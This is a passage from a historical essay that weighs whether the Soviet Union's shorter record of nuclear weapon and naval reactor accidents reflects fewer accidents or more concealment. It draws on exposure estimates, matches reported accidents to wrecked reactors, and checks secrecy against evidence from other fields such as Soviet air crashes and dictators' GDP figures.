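Thule also shows that a government can admit an accident and still hide the activity that caused it. Denmark had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule, although it had been circling over the base on a planned mission. Kristensen estimates that four to eight hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air over Greenland for almost a decade, and the Danish government had not been told. The Danish government published a full historical study of the flights only in 1997, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In 1968, anyone trying to judge whether American crews crashed unusually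 often would have known about the accident but not the number of flights.

### Soviet custody of the warheads

The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads away from the bombers and missiles that would carry them. In the first decade, according to Podvig, the weapons industry rather than the military stored them, as components that specialist crews had to assemble. The 12th Main Directorate took over in 1958. If an order to use the weapons had come, its staff would have taken them out of storage, moved them to a designated point and loaded them onto aircraft or fitted them to missiles. Until then, the bombers carried no bombs and the early ballistic missiles on duty had no warheads.

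This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when missiles in silos had to be ready for launch at short notice. The directorate's staff then fitted the warheads and handed the armed missiles over to their crews, but only after each missile was in its silo and fully fueled. This kept warheads away from the dangerous steps of lowering and fueling the missile. Podvig thinks such procedures probably prevented further accidents after the two silo explosions of 1967. Some risk remained, because an armed, fueled missile could still leak, as the one at Damascus did.

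The Soviet Navy could not keep its weapons in a depot until a crisis, because submarines on patrol had to carry them. From the late 1950s, crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles when they were loaded onto their vessels. A submarine's launch tube is also a much less controlled place than a silo. At Vilyuchinsk in 1977, the crew loaded a missile that already had its warhead, whereas missiles in silos received their warheads after loading. The known accidents fit these arrangements. Of the six in Podvig's inventory that meet the Pentagon's definition, four are naval, two are in missile silos and none involves an aircraft.

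Strategy explains much of the Soviet arrangement. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which would give them time to bring out the warheads. American planners feared an attack without warning, so they wanted weapons on the bombers at all times. Political leaders in Moscow also tightly controlled the release of weapons. A low number of armed flights is therefore not evidence that Soviet officers worried more about accidents than American officers did.

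### What remains without the aircraft

The American list ends in 1980 and includes 32 accidents, five of which did not involve aircraft. By the same definition, four Soviet accidents are known up to that year.

| Type of accident, up to 1980 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on land | 3 (1960, 1964, 1980) | 2 (both 1967) |
| Ships and submarines | 1 (1968) | 2 (1968, 1977) |
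| Storage and dismantling | 1 (1963) | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** |

Aircraft accidents account for almost all of the difference between the two lists. If the CIA was right about the nuclear torpedo that leaked aboard a Soviet submarine in 1972, the totals for other accidents are equal.

Four of the five American accidents were also hard to conceal. The Titan II blew up at Damascus, and the *Scorpion* was lost with its crew. An air defense missile burned with its warhead in New Jersey in 1960, and explosives blew up at the storage site in Texas in 1963. The exception was in South Dakota in December 1964, when a small rocket on a Minuteman missile fired while two airmen were repairing a security system in the silo. The nose section with the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor, but nothing exploded or leaked. A similar accident in a Soviet silo could easily have remained unknown.

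There are reasons to doubt that the similar totals reflect similar numbers of accidents:

- Leitenberg counted ten major Soviet accidents by 1976. The United States had only four outside aircraft by then, so if his count is right and most of his ten did not involve aircraft, the Soviet Union had more of these accidents.
- He also thought the American list too short. In his view it should include fires on aircraft carriers and on several other ships equipped for nuclear weapons.
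- Removing every aircraft accident is generous to the exposure argument. The three transport planes were moving weapons or their parts from place to place, which Soviet trains did too. With these three put back, the American total is eight and the Soviet total is still four.

No Soviet transport accident this serious is known. Trains may be safer than aircraft because they cannot fall from the sky, but accidents may also have been kept secret, since transport is the kind of work that Soviet memoirs cover worst.

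Leitenberg's first variable, the number of weapons, also supports the exposure explanation. All but one of the American accidents happened by 1968. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, when the Soviet one was still much smaller. Even if both countries had handled their weapons the same way, the Soviet Union should have had fewer accidents in those years.

### Could Soviet bombers have flown armed in secret?

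Podvig writes that there are no indications of armed patrols by Soviet bombers, which apparently took off with nuclear weapons only for tests. The argument depends heavily on this claim, but the evidence for it comes from the same thin record as the accidents. If the Soviet Union could hide accidents, perhaps it could also hide armed flights.

The Soviet Union could hardly have hidden patrols on the American scale. American and allied radars watched the Arctic approaches and would have noticed heavy bombers flying there every day for years. Radar cannot detect a bomb inside an aircraft, however, so this is better evidence against constant patrols than against armed ones. The lack of testimony from crews is stronger evidence against armed patrols. To keep a dozen bombers in the air, the Soviet Air Force would have needed a dozen fresh crews every day and hundreds over several years, besides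 the people who loaded the bombs. Soviet veterans have since described lost submarines, exploding missiles and false alarms, but Podvig found no account of an armed patrol.

Secret patrols would also have had less military value. SAC wanted the Soviets to know about its flights, and its commander, General Thomas Power, told Congress in February 1959, "We must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have it." Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote about the American bombers that stayed in the air around the clock during the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union might still have wanted to protect its bombers from a surprise attack, but it would have had little reason to hide this.

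These arguments make it close to certain that the Soviet Union flew no armed patrols, but only probable that it made no other armed flights. A bomber or transport plane that occasionally moved a warhead between bases would not have stood out on radar, and few people would have known about it. Podvig writes that most transfers of non-strategic weapons went by rail, which implies that some did not. Such flights matter for the comparison because most of the American aircraft accidents did not happen on airborne alert.

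Experts also disagree about whether Soviet bombers stood alert on the ground. Leitenberg reports that some did, although he did not know what share. Podvig states that the Soviet Union kept no bombers on high alert, either in the air or on the ground. Both could be right if Soviet crews and aircraft stood ready while the bombs remained in a nearby depot. Podvig is the better guide because he worked from later Russian histories, whereas Leitenberg gives no source and does not say whether the aircraft were loaded. Even a large Soviet ground alert with loaded bombs might have added only a few accidents to the Soviet record, since the American list includes at least three accidents involving armed aircraft during alert exercises on the ground.

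### A dangerous practice or careless handling?

The American list is better evidence of the danger of keeping armed bombers in the air than of the carelessness readers often infer from it. SAC's airborne alert had four accidents in only about 80 bomber-years, where a bomber-year is one bomber on alert for a year. Its ground alert amounted to about 4,000 bomber-years, based on adding up SAC's year-end figures for 1958 to 1967. Two accidents on the list clearly belong to ground alert, and a third, a fire on a parked B-47 in November 1958, may belong to it.

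| Form of alert | Bomber-years | Accidents | Bomber-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | about 4,000 | 2 or 3 | 1,300 to 2,000 |
| In the air | about 80 | 4 | about 20 |

By this estimate, a bomber on airborne alert was 60 to 100 times as likely to have a serious accident as one on ground alert. With so few accidents, the true ratio could be quite different, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The same command ran both kinds of alert, with similar training and rules, so flying must explain most of the difference.

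There is some evidence that Americans were careless with their weapons. The crew at Thule should not have had cushions next to a heater. During the Cuban crisis, according to Ritter, special orders let missile crews bypass certain safety regulations so that more missiles would be usable. A history of the 4245th Strategic Wing for March 1962, when one of its Chrome Dome operations ended, records three Bent Spears or other nuclear incidents. Leitenberg found that the Navy alone reported 628 minor events between 1965 and 1985, although only 266 involved the weapons themselves. He also notes that when McNamara took office in 1961, some weapons, or the places where they were stored, had no padlocks.

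The American records don't show that the Americans were more careless than the Soviets, because there are no comparable Soviet records. No one has published a count of minor incidents in the Soviet Navy's handling of its weapons. Early Soviet weapons also lacked devices to block unauthorized use, and human error set off the missile at Vilyuchinsk.

Intercontinental missiles allow a fairer comparison. SAC's year-end figures add up to about 17,000 missile-years on alert from 1960 to 1980. The Pentagon's list includes two accidents from that period, the fall in South Dakota and the explosion at Damascus. The Soviet force overtook the American one in size around 1970, so its total was probably similar, and it also had two known accidents. Two accidents are too few to give a precise rate, and unreported accidents in Soviet silos may be missing. Still, for the weapons the two countries handled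 most alike, the known records give no reason to think American crews were more careless than Soviet ones.

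## Accident rates on nuclear submarines

The Soviet Navy has a much longer list of accidents on nuclear-powered vessels than all the Western navies together, although it disclosed less. Soviet secrecy cannot explain this gap and probably makes it look smaller than it was. Outsiders can also estimate each navy's exposure to accidents, because they know roughly how many reactors it had in service and for how long. Most of these accidents damaged ships and power plants rather than weapons, so they are evidence of how safely the Soviet Navy ran its submarines, but not of how safely the 12th Main Directorate handled warheads.

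### Events and reactor-years

In his 1996 study, Ølgaard examined 61 reported events on nuclear ships, nearly all of them submarines: 54 Soviet or Russian, six American and one French. He considered only events that involved the propulsion plant, serious radiation exposure, a fire or explosion, a seawater leak or a sinking. He left out collisions and groundings because they seldom did serious damage to hulls that can withstand depth charges. After discarding weak reports and duplicates, he kept 35 Soviet events, five American ones and the French one.

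Sixteen of the 35 Soviet events were reactor accidents. In nine of these, the reactor lost its cooling. Fuel without cooling can melt even after a reactor shuts down, because it keeps producing heat. This heat is at first 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power and still about 0.5 percent a day later. Another five were criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction starts by mistake and the power rises within milliseconds. There were few details about the other two.

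All five criticality accidents happened while the reactor was shut down for refueling, repairs or tests. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) describes two that followed the same sequence twenty years apart. In February 1965, workers refueled a reactor on the submarine K-11 and put its lid back slightly out of place. They had to lift the lid again with the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction, attached to it. A beam above the lid should have stopped it from rising too far, but the workers had placed the beam too high. The rods came out of the core and the reactor went critical. The same mistakes with the lid and the beam caused the explosion at Chazhma Bay in August 1985. The repetition fits Podvig's argument that secrecy limits what an organization learns from its mishaps, although it is unclear what the workers in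 1985 knew about the earlier accident.

Ølgaard estimated that up to 1994 naval reactors had been in service for 7,700 reactor-years in the Soviet Union and Russia and 4,100 in the West, of which 3,600 were American. He classed an event as severe if it sank the vessel, killed more than five people, or led the navy to replace the reactors or retire the vessel. An event can appear in more than one row of the table.

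| Type of event | Soviet and Russian events | Per 1,000 reactor-years | Western events | Per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 35 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Severe events | 20 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Reactor accidents | 16 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet rate was three to four times the Western one, both for all events and for severe events. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rates had been equal, there would have been about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all 16 reactor accidents happening on the Soviet side, and about a 1 in 50 chance of a split in severe events at least as lopsided as 20 to 3.

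The gap between Soviet and Western accident rates is wider per vessel than per reactor, because most Soviet submarines had two reactors and Western ones had one. *Operational and accident survey of Russian nuclear submarines for risk assessments* (Reistad, Hustveit and Roudak, 2008) gives 9,335 reactor-years but only 4,991 vessel-years for Russian submarines from 1959 to 2007. At that ratio, the 7,700 Soviet reactor-years are about 4,100 vessel-years, the same as the Western total. The Soviet rate per vessel was therefore nearly six times the Western one for all events (35 to 6) and nearly seven times for severe events (20 to 3). Reactor-years are the better measure for reactor accidents, since each reactor can fail. Vessel-years are better for fires and explosions, which made up 11 of the 35 Soviet events.

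Adjusting for time at sea would probably widen the gap further. Oberg pointed out that American missile submarines spent much more of their time at sea than Soviet ones. According to Reistad and Ølgaard, the first generation of Soviet nuclear submarines averaged only about 1,000 days of operation over their careers.

### Matching accidents to wrecked reactors

A wrecked reactor is large and highly radioactive, so a navy has to store it or dump it somewhere. The 1993 Russian white book disclosed what the Soviet Union had dumped at sea, and other sources described submarines with damaged cores that were awaiting disposal. Ølgaard tried to match each of these to a reported accident.

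| Reactor or vessel | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| K-19, reactors dumped in 1965 | Loss of cooling, 1961 |
| K-11, reactors dumped in 1965 | Criticality accident, 1965 |
| K-3 and K-5, reactors dumped in 1965 and 1966 | No accident; the Navy replaced a weak early design |
| Icebreaker *Lenin*, reactors dumped in 1967 | Loss of cooling, 1966 |
| K-140, reactor dumped in 1972 | Criticality accident, 1968 |
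| Two reactors without fuel, dumped in the Sea of Japan in 1978 | Unclear |
| K-27, entire submarine sunk in 1981 | Loss of cooling, 1968 |
| K-222, reactors dumped in 1988 | Criticality accident, 1980 |
| Core plate without fuel, dumped off Kamchatka in 1989 | Unclear |
| Five submarines with damaged cores, awaiting disposal | Four losses of cooling (1972, 1979, 1985, 1989) and the Chazhma Bay accident (1985) |

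Reported accidents account for the damage on eleven vessels. If the Soviet Navy had wrecked many more reactors in unreported accidents, many wrecked reactors should have no explanation. Only the two unclear cases remain, and planned replacement would explain them as well as an accident would, because neither contained fuel. A Western source also claimed that the Pacific Fleet had one more submarine with a damaged core, but Ølgaard found little evidence for it. There were therefore probably no more than two or three unknown accidents that wrecked a Soviet naval reactor.

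His list also included vague reports of two reactor accidents and six propulsion failures. He could account for every dumped and damaged reactor without them, so he concluded that these incidents had probably not been very serious.

At least one wrecked reactor is missing from the table. In January 1970, a reactor on K-320, a submarine under construction in Gorky, went critical during a test. The builders replaced it, but none of the dumped reactors matches the one they removed. The accident reports and the disposal records may also share some Russian sources, so an accident missing from one could be missing from the other. The method also works only for accidents that ruined a reactor, because most fires, floods and small leaks left nothing to dump.

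### How many accidents would the West have had to hide?

Ølgaard warned that his ratio of Soviet to Western events could mislead, because the US Navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity. The figures allow a test of this. If the true accident rates were equal, then:

**hidden Western accidents = Soviet accidents × (Western exposure ÷ Soviet exposure) − known Western accidents**

| Type of event | Western events expected at the Soviet rate | Known Western events | Hidden events needed | Hidden events needed, counting per vessel |
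|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | about 19 | 6 | about 13 | about 29 |
| Severe events | about 11 | 3 | about 8 | about 17 |
| Reactor accidents | about 8.5 | 0 | 8 or 9 | about 16 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the Soviet list is complete. Counting by reactor-years, the West would have had to hide about five more accidents for every ten missing from the Soviet list.

It is easy to believe that Ølgaard's list is missing thirteen American events of any kind. The only American fire or explosion on it is the possible weapon failure on the *Scorpion*, and it is implausible that a fleet with 3,600 reactor-years had no others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunk Nuclear Subs Stir Global Worries Of Ocean Pollution* reports that the Center for Technology Assessment, an antinuclear group in Washington, found at least 1,445 mishaps of varying severity on American nuclear submarines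 from 1969 to 1989. If 1 percent of these met Ølgaard's criteria and were not already on his list, they would close the gap per reactor-year. His sources could have missed them even if the Navy had not kept them secret.

It is much harder to believe that eight severe events are missing. The three known ones are the losses of the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, and a steam explosion that killed ten men on the French submarine *Emeraude* in 1994. A Western navy could hardly conceal a sinking, and to conceal the cause of six or more deaths it would have to deceive the families for decades. It could more easily hide an accident that killed nobody but ruined a reactor. However, outsiders track when nuclear submarines are built and retired, so they would probably have noticed if several had left service unusually early.

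Reactor accidents might leave little for outsiders to detect. A submarine's hull contains most of the radioactivity, and Norwegian measurements near K-192 found little even after its fuel was damaged. To hide eight or nine such accidents, the navies would therefore mainly have had to keep their own people quiet, including crews, shipyard workers and doctors. American submariners do seem to have kept their oath of secrecy better than Russian ones did after 1991, so one or two hidden accidents are conceivable. But it is not conceivable that eight or nine stayed hidden without a single veteran giving a convincing account. The US Navy's accident-free record has also grown longer, reaching 6,200 reactor-years by 2021 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*. At the old Soviet rate, the navy would have had about 13 reactor accidents in that time.

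The conclusion depends on the number of Soviet accidents. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts only five that damaged a reactor beyond repair. At that rate, the West would have had fewer than three, and there is about a one in eight chance that it would have had none. But five looks too low given the eleven vessels that Ølgaard matched. Four of his 16 reactor accidents involved reactors cooled by liquid metal, a type that the US Navy gave up early, but the expected Western number is still about six without them.

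The Soviet Navy therefore almost certainly had a higher rate of reactor accidents than the U.S. Navy, and probably a higher rate of severe accidents in general. It is unclear whether it also had more small fires and leaks per reactor-year.

### Submarines lost at sea

Sinkings fit this conclusion less well. Up to 1994, five nuclear-powered submarines sank in operation and stayed on the seabed: the *Thresher*, the *Scorpion*, and the Soviet K-8, K-219 and *Komsomolets*. The missile submarine that the Soviets lost in 1968 is not counted because it ran on diesel engines. The loss rate was about 0.5 per 1,000 reactor-years for the West and 0.4 for the Soviet Union. The gap disappears for the accidents that are hardest to hide, as one would expect if the US Navy had concealed lesser ones.

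This is the best evidence for the suspicion that publicity explains the difference, but it rests on only five losses. Even if Soviet submarines sank 3.5 times as often per reactor-year, there would be about a 13 percent chance that at least two of the five losses were Western.

Although the totals are similar, the American losses came earlier. Both happened in the 1960s, while the three Soviet losses came between 1970 and 1989, and in 2000 Russia lost the *Kursk* with all 118 men aboard after a practice torpedo exploded. *Silent Dangers* (Benda, Chandra and colleagues, 2019) gives the most widely accepted explanation for the loss of the *Thresher*. A seawater pipe failed during a deep dive, the flooding shut down the reactor, and ice in the air pipes prevented the crew from emptying the ballast tanks to surface. The US Navy then set up a safety program, SUBSAFE, with stricter inspections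 and stronger pipe joints. No submarine certified under it has been lost, and the *Scorpion* had not been certified.

The totals also depend on which sinkings are counted. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that some American submarines sank before entering service, after leaving it or in a shipyard, and that the Navy raised some and used them again. A broader count that included K-429, which the Soviets later raised, and K-159, which sank under tow in 2003 after its retirement, would also have to include the comparable American cases.

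Few Soviet losses of this kind are probably missing from the record. *Latest nuclear mishaps join a long and threatening list*, a newspaper article from August 1983, reports that the Pentagon disclosed a sinking, evidently that of K-429, within about two months. Its sources thought that more than 90 men had died, but the actual number was 16. One émigré told American intelligence that another submarine, presumably nuclear, sank near Severomorsk around 1968 and that its crew of 90 died. Oberg repeats the story but cautions that such hearsay needs to be judged case by case, and Ølgaard does not count it among the losses.

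### Longer lists of smaller accidents

The choice of sources matters a great deal in counts that include minor events. In June 1989 William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace published *Naval Accidents 1945–1988*, a chronology covering all kinds of ships from many navies. *This Day in History* gives its total as 1,276 accidents. Arkin and Handler reported that at least 50 nuclear warheads and nine reactors lay on the ocean floor, including 43 Soviet warheads and six Soviet reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Arkin thought there were probably more Soviet ones, and the white book confirmed this for the reactors four years later.

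Comms Museum's *Chronology of Naval Accidents 1945 to 1988*, an edited reprint, lists no Soviet Navy accidents among its more than 160 entries from February 1945 to September 1954, though it includes capsized American launches and many small fires on British destroyers. The Soviets appear only as commentators, for example when the publication *Red Fleet* ridiculed the grounding of the battleship USS *Missouri* in 1950. The Soviet Navy surely had fires and collisions in those ten years, so their absence reflects what Arkin and Handler could find out.

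Combining sources does not solve the problem of unequal disclosure. Benda and colleagues, a team of graduate students, compiled 483 cases on nuclear submarines, 210 from Arkin and Handler and 191 from the 2008 survey of Russian submarines. For each class, they divided the number of cases by the number of vessels and by the years the class was in service. American classes, excluding experimental ones, averaged 0.044 cases per vessel per year. The Soviet Echo II class had 0.056, the November class 0.071, and the Hotel I class 0.223, the highest value.

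By this measure, the Echo II class was only about 1.3 times as bad as the American average, a much smaller gap than in the 1996 study. The American figure is about 30 times the Western rate from 1996. The students included collisions, their most frequent type of case, and groundings, which Western sources are more likely to report. They relied mainly on English-language sources and expected researchers who read Russian to find more minor Soviet cases. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that the two fleets were similarly safe.

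Russian sources have already lengthened the list of Soviet incidents considerably. Reistad and Ølgaard reviewed 110 Russian incidents in 2006, and Reistad and colleagues listed 165 safety-related events two years later. Many of the additions are minor. The Moscow Times' *Untold Story Of Sub Leaks* describes a Greenpeace study that includes an example of the sort of event that surfaces late. In 1986 a crew in Cam Ranh Bay, Vietnam, put the wrong additive into the reactor's cooling system, radiation readings jumped, and the men thought they had a meltdown.

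The number of serious accidents has grown far less. Reistad and colleagues classed only 17 of their 165 events as accidents, and the rest as incidents or deviations. That is 1.8 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the 1996 study's 2.1 reactor accidents, although the definitions may differ. They did list 14 losses of coolant and seven criticality events, compared with six and five in 2006. But at least four of these 21 events must have been classed as less serious, since there were only 17 accidents.

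The revised total of 165 Russian events amounts to about 18 per 1,000 reactor-years, twelve times the Western rate of 1996. Most of the increase over the old total comes from a more thorough search of the Russian record, so a fair comparison would need an equally thorough search of the American record, including the 1,445 mishaps.

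## Checks on hidden records in other fields

Most Soviet weapon accidents still have no official record to check the rumors against. Civil aviation offers a better test. The Soviet government kept many airliner crashes quiet when they happened, but detailed lists of them now exist, so researchers can compare what the public heard then with what is known today.

### Soviet air crashes

In October 1958 a Tu-104, the first Soviet jet airliner, crashed east of Moscow on a flight from Peking. Time reported 65 deaths and called it the first crash of the type that the Soviet Union had acknowledged. According to the magazine, the government announced a crash only if it happened abroad or the plane carried foreigners, and this flight had carried Chinese officials, four West Germans and a Briton. Modern lists give 80 deaths and include another Tu-104 crash two months earlier, near Chita in Siberia,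 which killed 64 people. The public had therefore heard of only one of the two crashes, and of 65 of the 144 deaths.

The silence continued for years. In August 1969 NZPA-Reuter had to piece together its report of a crash at Moscow's Vnukovo airport from unofficial accounts. About 30 ambulances had raced there, but an airport official would say only that a plane had caught fire and that it was all over, and told the reporter to go away. Modern lists show ten airliner crashes in the Soviet Union in 1970 and 1971 that each killed at least 20 people. Together these crashes, one of them caused by a bomb, killed 521 people.

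Unofficial accounts could also make an accident look worse than it was. On December 31, 1970, an Il-18 crashed on takeoff from Leningrad. Western airlines heard about it from staff of Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, and according to early reports, all 88 people aboard had died. The Soviet investigation found that 86 people were aboard and six of them died.

Even crashes too visible to hide could get little press coverage. In *Letecké nehody v době normalizace v československém tisku*, a study of air accidents in the Czechoslovak press, Šírová found 18 articles in two newspapers about a Yugoslav airliner that crashed in Czechoslovakia in 1972. The same papers ran four articles about a Soviet airliner that crashed in Prague a year later, killing more than twice as many people. Politics may not explain the whole difference, since the Yugoslav crash also involved a suspected bomb and a survivor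 who had fallen about ten kilometers.

Foreign intelligence was a better check than the newspapers. In a secret report on Aeroflot, *USSR* (1983), the CIA counted at least ten crashes of scheduled airliners in twelve months of 1972–73, which killed more than 500 people.

In July 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, the Flight Safety Foundation (1991) published Soviet accident rates in its *Flight Safety Digest*, alongside rates for the United States and the rest of the world. The rates cover large aircraft on scheduled passenger services.

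| Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours: USSR | US | Other countries | Deaths per million boardings: USSR | US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1976–80 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1981–85 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1986–90 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If these figures are right, the airline safety record that the Soviet Union hid was poor by American standards and fairly ordinary by those of the rest of the world. In the early 1970s, a Soviet passenger was almost four times as likely to die on a flight as an American one. But Soviet airliners had about as many fatal accidents per flight hour as those of other countries in the 1970s, and fewer in the 1980s.

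The figures presumably came from Soviet officials, and a later estimate is much higher. Dempsey (2022), in *Breaking Up Aeroflot*, puts the Soviet death rate for 1986–1990 at 2.2 per million passengers, three times the published rate. With about 120 million passengers a year, that implies some 1,300 deaths over the five years. The Soviet tables give only 778 for all civil aircraft, including helicopters and light planes. Officials may have left accidents out, or a later list may include military crashes. The 2.2 rate may also be a mistake, because the *Digest*, one of Dempsey's sources, uses 2.2 as the factor by which deaths fell from the previous five years.

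A government that could keep a crash with 64 deaths out of the news could surely have hidden a damaged warhead. This weakens the assumption that a very serious accident must become public when it happens. But the airline crashes eventually became public, which is consistent with Podvig's belief that the worst Soviet weapon accidents are known by now.

### Growth figures and satellite lights

A government can also publish a number and falsify it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested official growth figures against the brightness of countries at night, as satellites recorded it. Lights generally become brighter as an economy grows, and no statistics office can edit them. In simplified form, the test estimates this equation:

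**reported growth = a + (b + c × autocracy) × growth in lights**

Here *b* is the growth a fully democratic country typically reports for a given increase in light, and *c* is the extra growth a more authoritarian country reports for the same increase. If autocracies reported growth honestly, and their lights followed their economies as closely as elsewhere, *c* would be zero.

Martinez used data for 1992 to 2013 and found that *c* was well above zero. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

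Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the result. This matters because less industry or worse electricity supply could change how lights relate to growth in autocracies even without manipulation. The timing also points to manipulation. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, all times when a government has more to gain from a good figure. He told VOA (2022) that democracies have media, an opposition and often freedom of information requests to keep the numbers in check, and that undemocratic governments largely lack these.

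The 35 percent figure cannot be used to correct Soviet accident counts. It is an average across many countries, the data begin after the Soviet Union ended, and exaggerating a growth rate is different from leaving out an accident. The method is more useful than the figure because it relies on a physical trace that the government does not control. The closest equivalent for Soviet accidents is Ølgaard's matching of reported reactor accidents to wrecked reactors. Nobody has found a physical trace of this kind for mishaps with warheads in depots.

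### Why better reporting can look like worse conduct

A hospital unit that reports many errors may be dangerous, or it may just be honest. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard scholar of organizations, published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units in 1996. Investigators reviewed patients' charts and asked the staff about mistakes, and Edmondson surveyed the same staff about how well their teams worked. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but their records showed more. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units. Nurses tended to discuss mistakes openly in the units with many recorded errors, while those in the units with few were afraid of blame.

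Candor is therefore the more likely explanation, although eight units are a small sample and nobody could count the errors that staff hid. In a much larger 2015 comparison of English hospitals, Howell and colleagues found no association between the number of incidents a hospital reported and its death rate. This suggests that the 1,000 or so events in the American incident file are a poor basis for comparing American crews with crews whose file is closed.

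The same problem can distort a trend over time. Scholars rate governments on torture, political imprisonment and killings largely from yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and these ratings had shown no improvement in 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. According to Moore, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, governments gave up some of their worst practices, and monitors moved on to criticizing lesser ones.

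Fariss built a statistical model in which the standard behind the yearly reports could change over time, while the standard for recording mass killings stayed fixed. The corrected estimates showed that human rights had improved. A later article, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found that, after allowing for stricter monitoring, ratifying the UN Convention Against Torture was associated with more respect for human rights. Without that correction, countries that ratified the convention had seemed more abusive than countries that did not.

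David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute this. They replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and still got Fariss's improving trend, so they concluded that it came almost entirely from the decline in mass killings. Fariss replied that they had offered little evidence that standards had stayed the same. Comparing only nuclear accidents that nobody could hide raises a similar problem. It avoids most of the bias from unequal disclosure, but the result may hold only for severe events. Fariss's basic point is easier to accept for accidents, since lists of Russian submarine events grew by dozens of entries when researchers searched more thoroughly, long after most of the events.

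### Industrial accidents as a guide to weapon safety

In his interview with Drollette, Schlosser said he would bet that the Soviet Union had a number of Broken Arrows, because it had a high rate of industrial accidents. In his view, a country with many industrial accidents will also have trouble managing other complex technology, so its industrial accident rate is a good proxy for the likelihood of nuclear close calls.

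Using the proxy to compare two countries assumes that the ratio of weapon accidents to industrial accidents is the same in both. That could be true if both kinds of accident have national causes, such as poor equipment, pressure to meet production targets or drinking at work. The CIA's report on Aeroflot describes pilots who arrived for duty drunk, particularly on domestic flights, and former military pilots who flew airliners as hard as they had flown fighters. The proxy also requires a reliable industrial accident rate, which is hard to get for a country that concealed plane crashes.

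The airline figures are one of the few available tests of how stable a national accident rate is, and they give Schlosser's argument little support. Soviet aviation looks far more dangerous than American aviation in every period, but its rate of fatal accidents per flight hour fell by two-thirds in fifteen years. The changes also differed by type of aircraft. In 1990 three times as many people died in helicopter accidents as in 1989, while the number of fatal accidents on large airplanes rose only from three to four. Anyone using the proxy would have to decide which of these rates represents the country.

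The larger difficulty is that the Soviet state could make selected operations safer than the rest. In the 1970s, according to the CIA, Aeroflot put its best-trained and most experienced pilots on international routes, where a crash would have embarrassed the country. Nuclear warheads had even higher priority, and a separate directorate handled them with its own depots and specialists. The directorate's safety record could have been much better than that of Soviet factories, but it could also have been worse than its privileges suggest, because a closed organization has fewer outsiders to notice bad habits.

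The Soviet Navy's reactor accidents fit Schlosser's proxy better, and they show that military priority did not guarantee safety. But submarine crews ran reactors continuously at sea, while the directorate kept most of its warheads in storage. A high industrial accident rate is thus a reason to suspect unreported Soviet weapon accidents, but it cannot show how many there were. It is weakest as evidence about accidents at depots and on trains, where direct evidence is also scarcest.

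### Does secrecy cause accidents?

Secrecy may make accidents more frequent as well as hide them. Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that secrecy within and between organizations keeps them from learning, and Podvig makes a similar argument about barriers inside nuclear complexes. If a crew discovers a fault and its report stays within its own service, the designers who could remove the fault never see the report, and another crew runs into the same problem.

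In the clearest known example, Sandia's two leading safety engineers had never seen the military's incident file, though nobody has identified a particular accident they would have prevented had they read it. They and their colleagues also worked out many of the dangers by other means. When Sandia gave its warning in 1974, the main obstacle was officials who did not want to act. Schlosser told Drollette that safety improvements usually follow accidents, especially publicly known ones, and that secretive bureaucracies are under less pressure to change. In the 1970s, that lack of pressure may have done more harm than the engineers not seeing the file.

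Soviet aviation shows that an organization can learn without informing the public. After the two Tu-104 crashes of 1958, engineers modified the aircraft's tail and lowered its maximum altitude. After the crashes of 1972–73, the government set up a committee on aviation safety. But lessons could come late, as with the An-10 airliner. Part of a wing broke off one in March 1971, killing 65 people, but Aeroflot retired the type only after another lost both wings in May 1972, killing 122.

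Russian flying did not become safer after Soviet secrecy ended, either. By Dempsey's figures, the death rate rose after 1991, and in the worst years, 2001 and 2006, about one in 100,000 people who boarded a Russian airliner died. Dempsey blames the hasty breakup of Aeroflot into hundreds of airlines, many of them short of money, with badly trained pilots and little oversight. These changes could easily have outweighed any benefit from greater openness, so the figures do not refute Sagan and Podvig, but they do suggest that secrecy affected safety less than money, training and supervision did.

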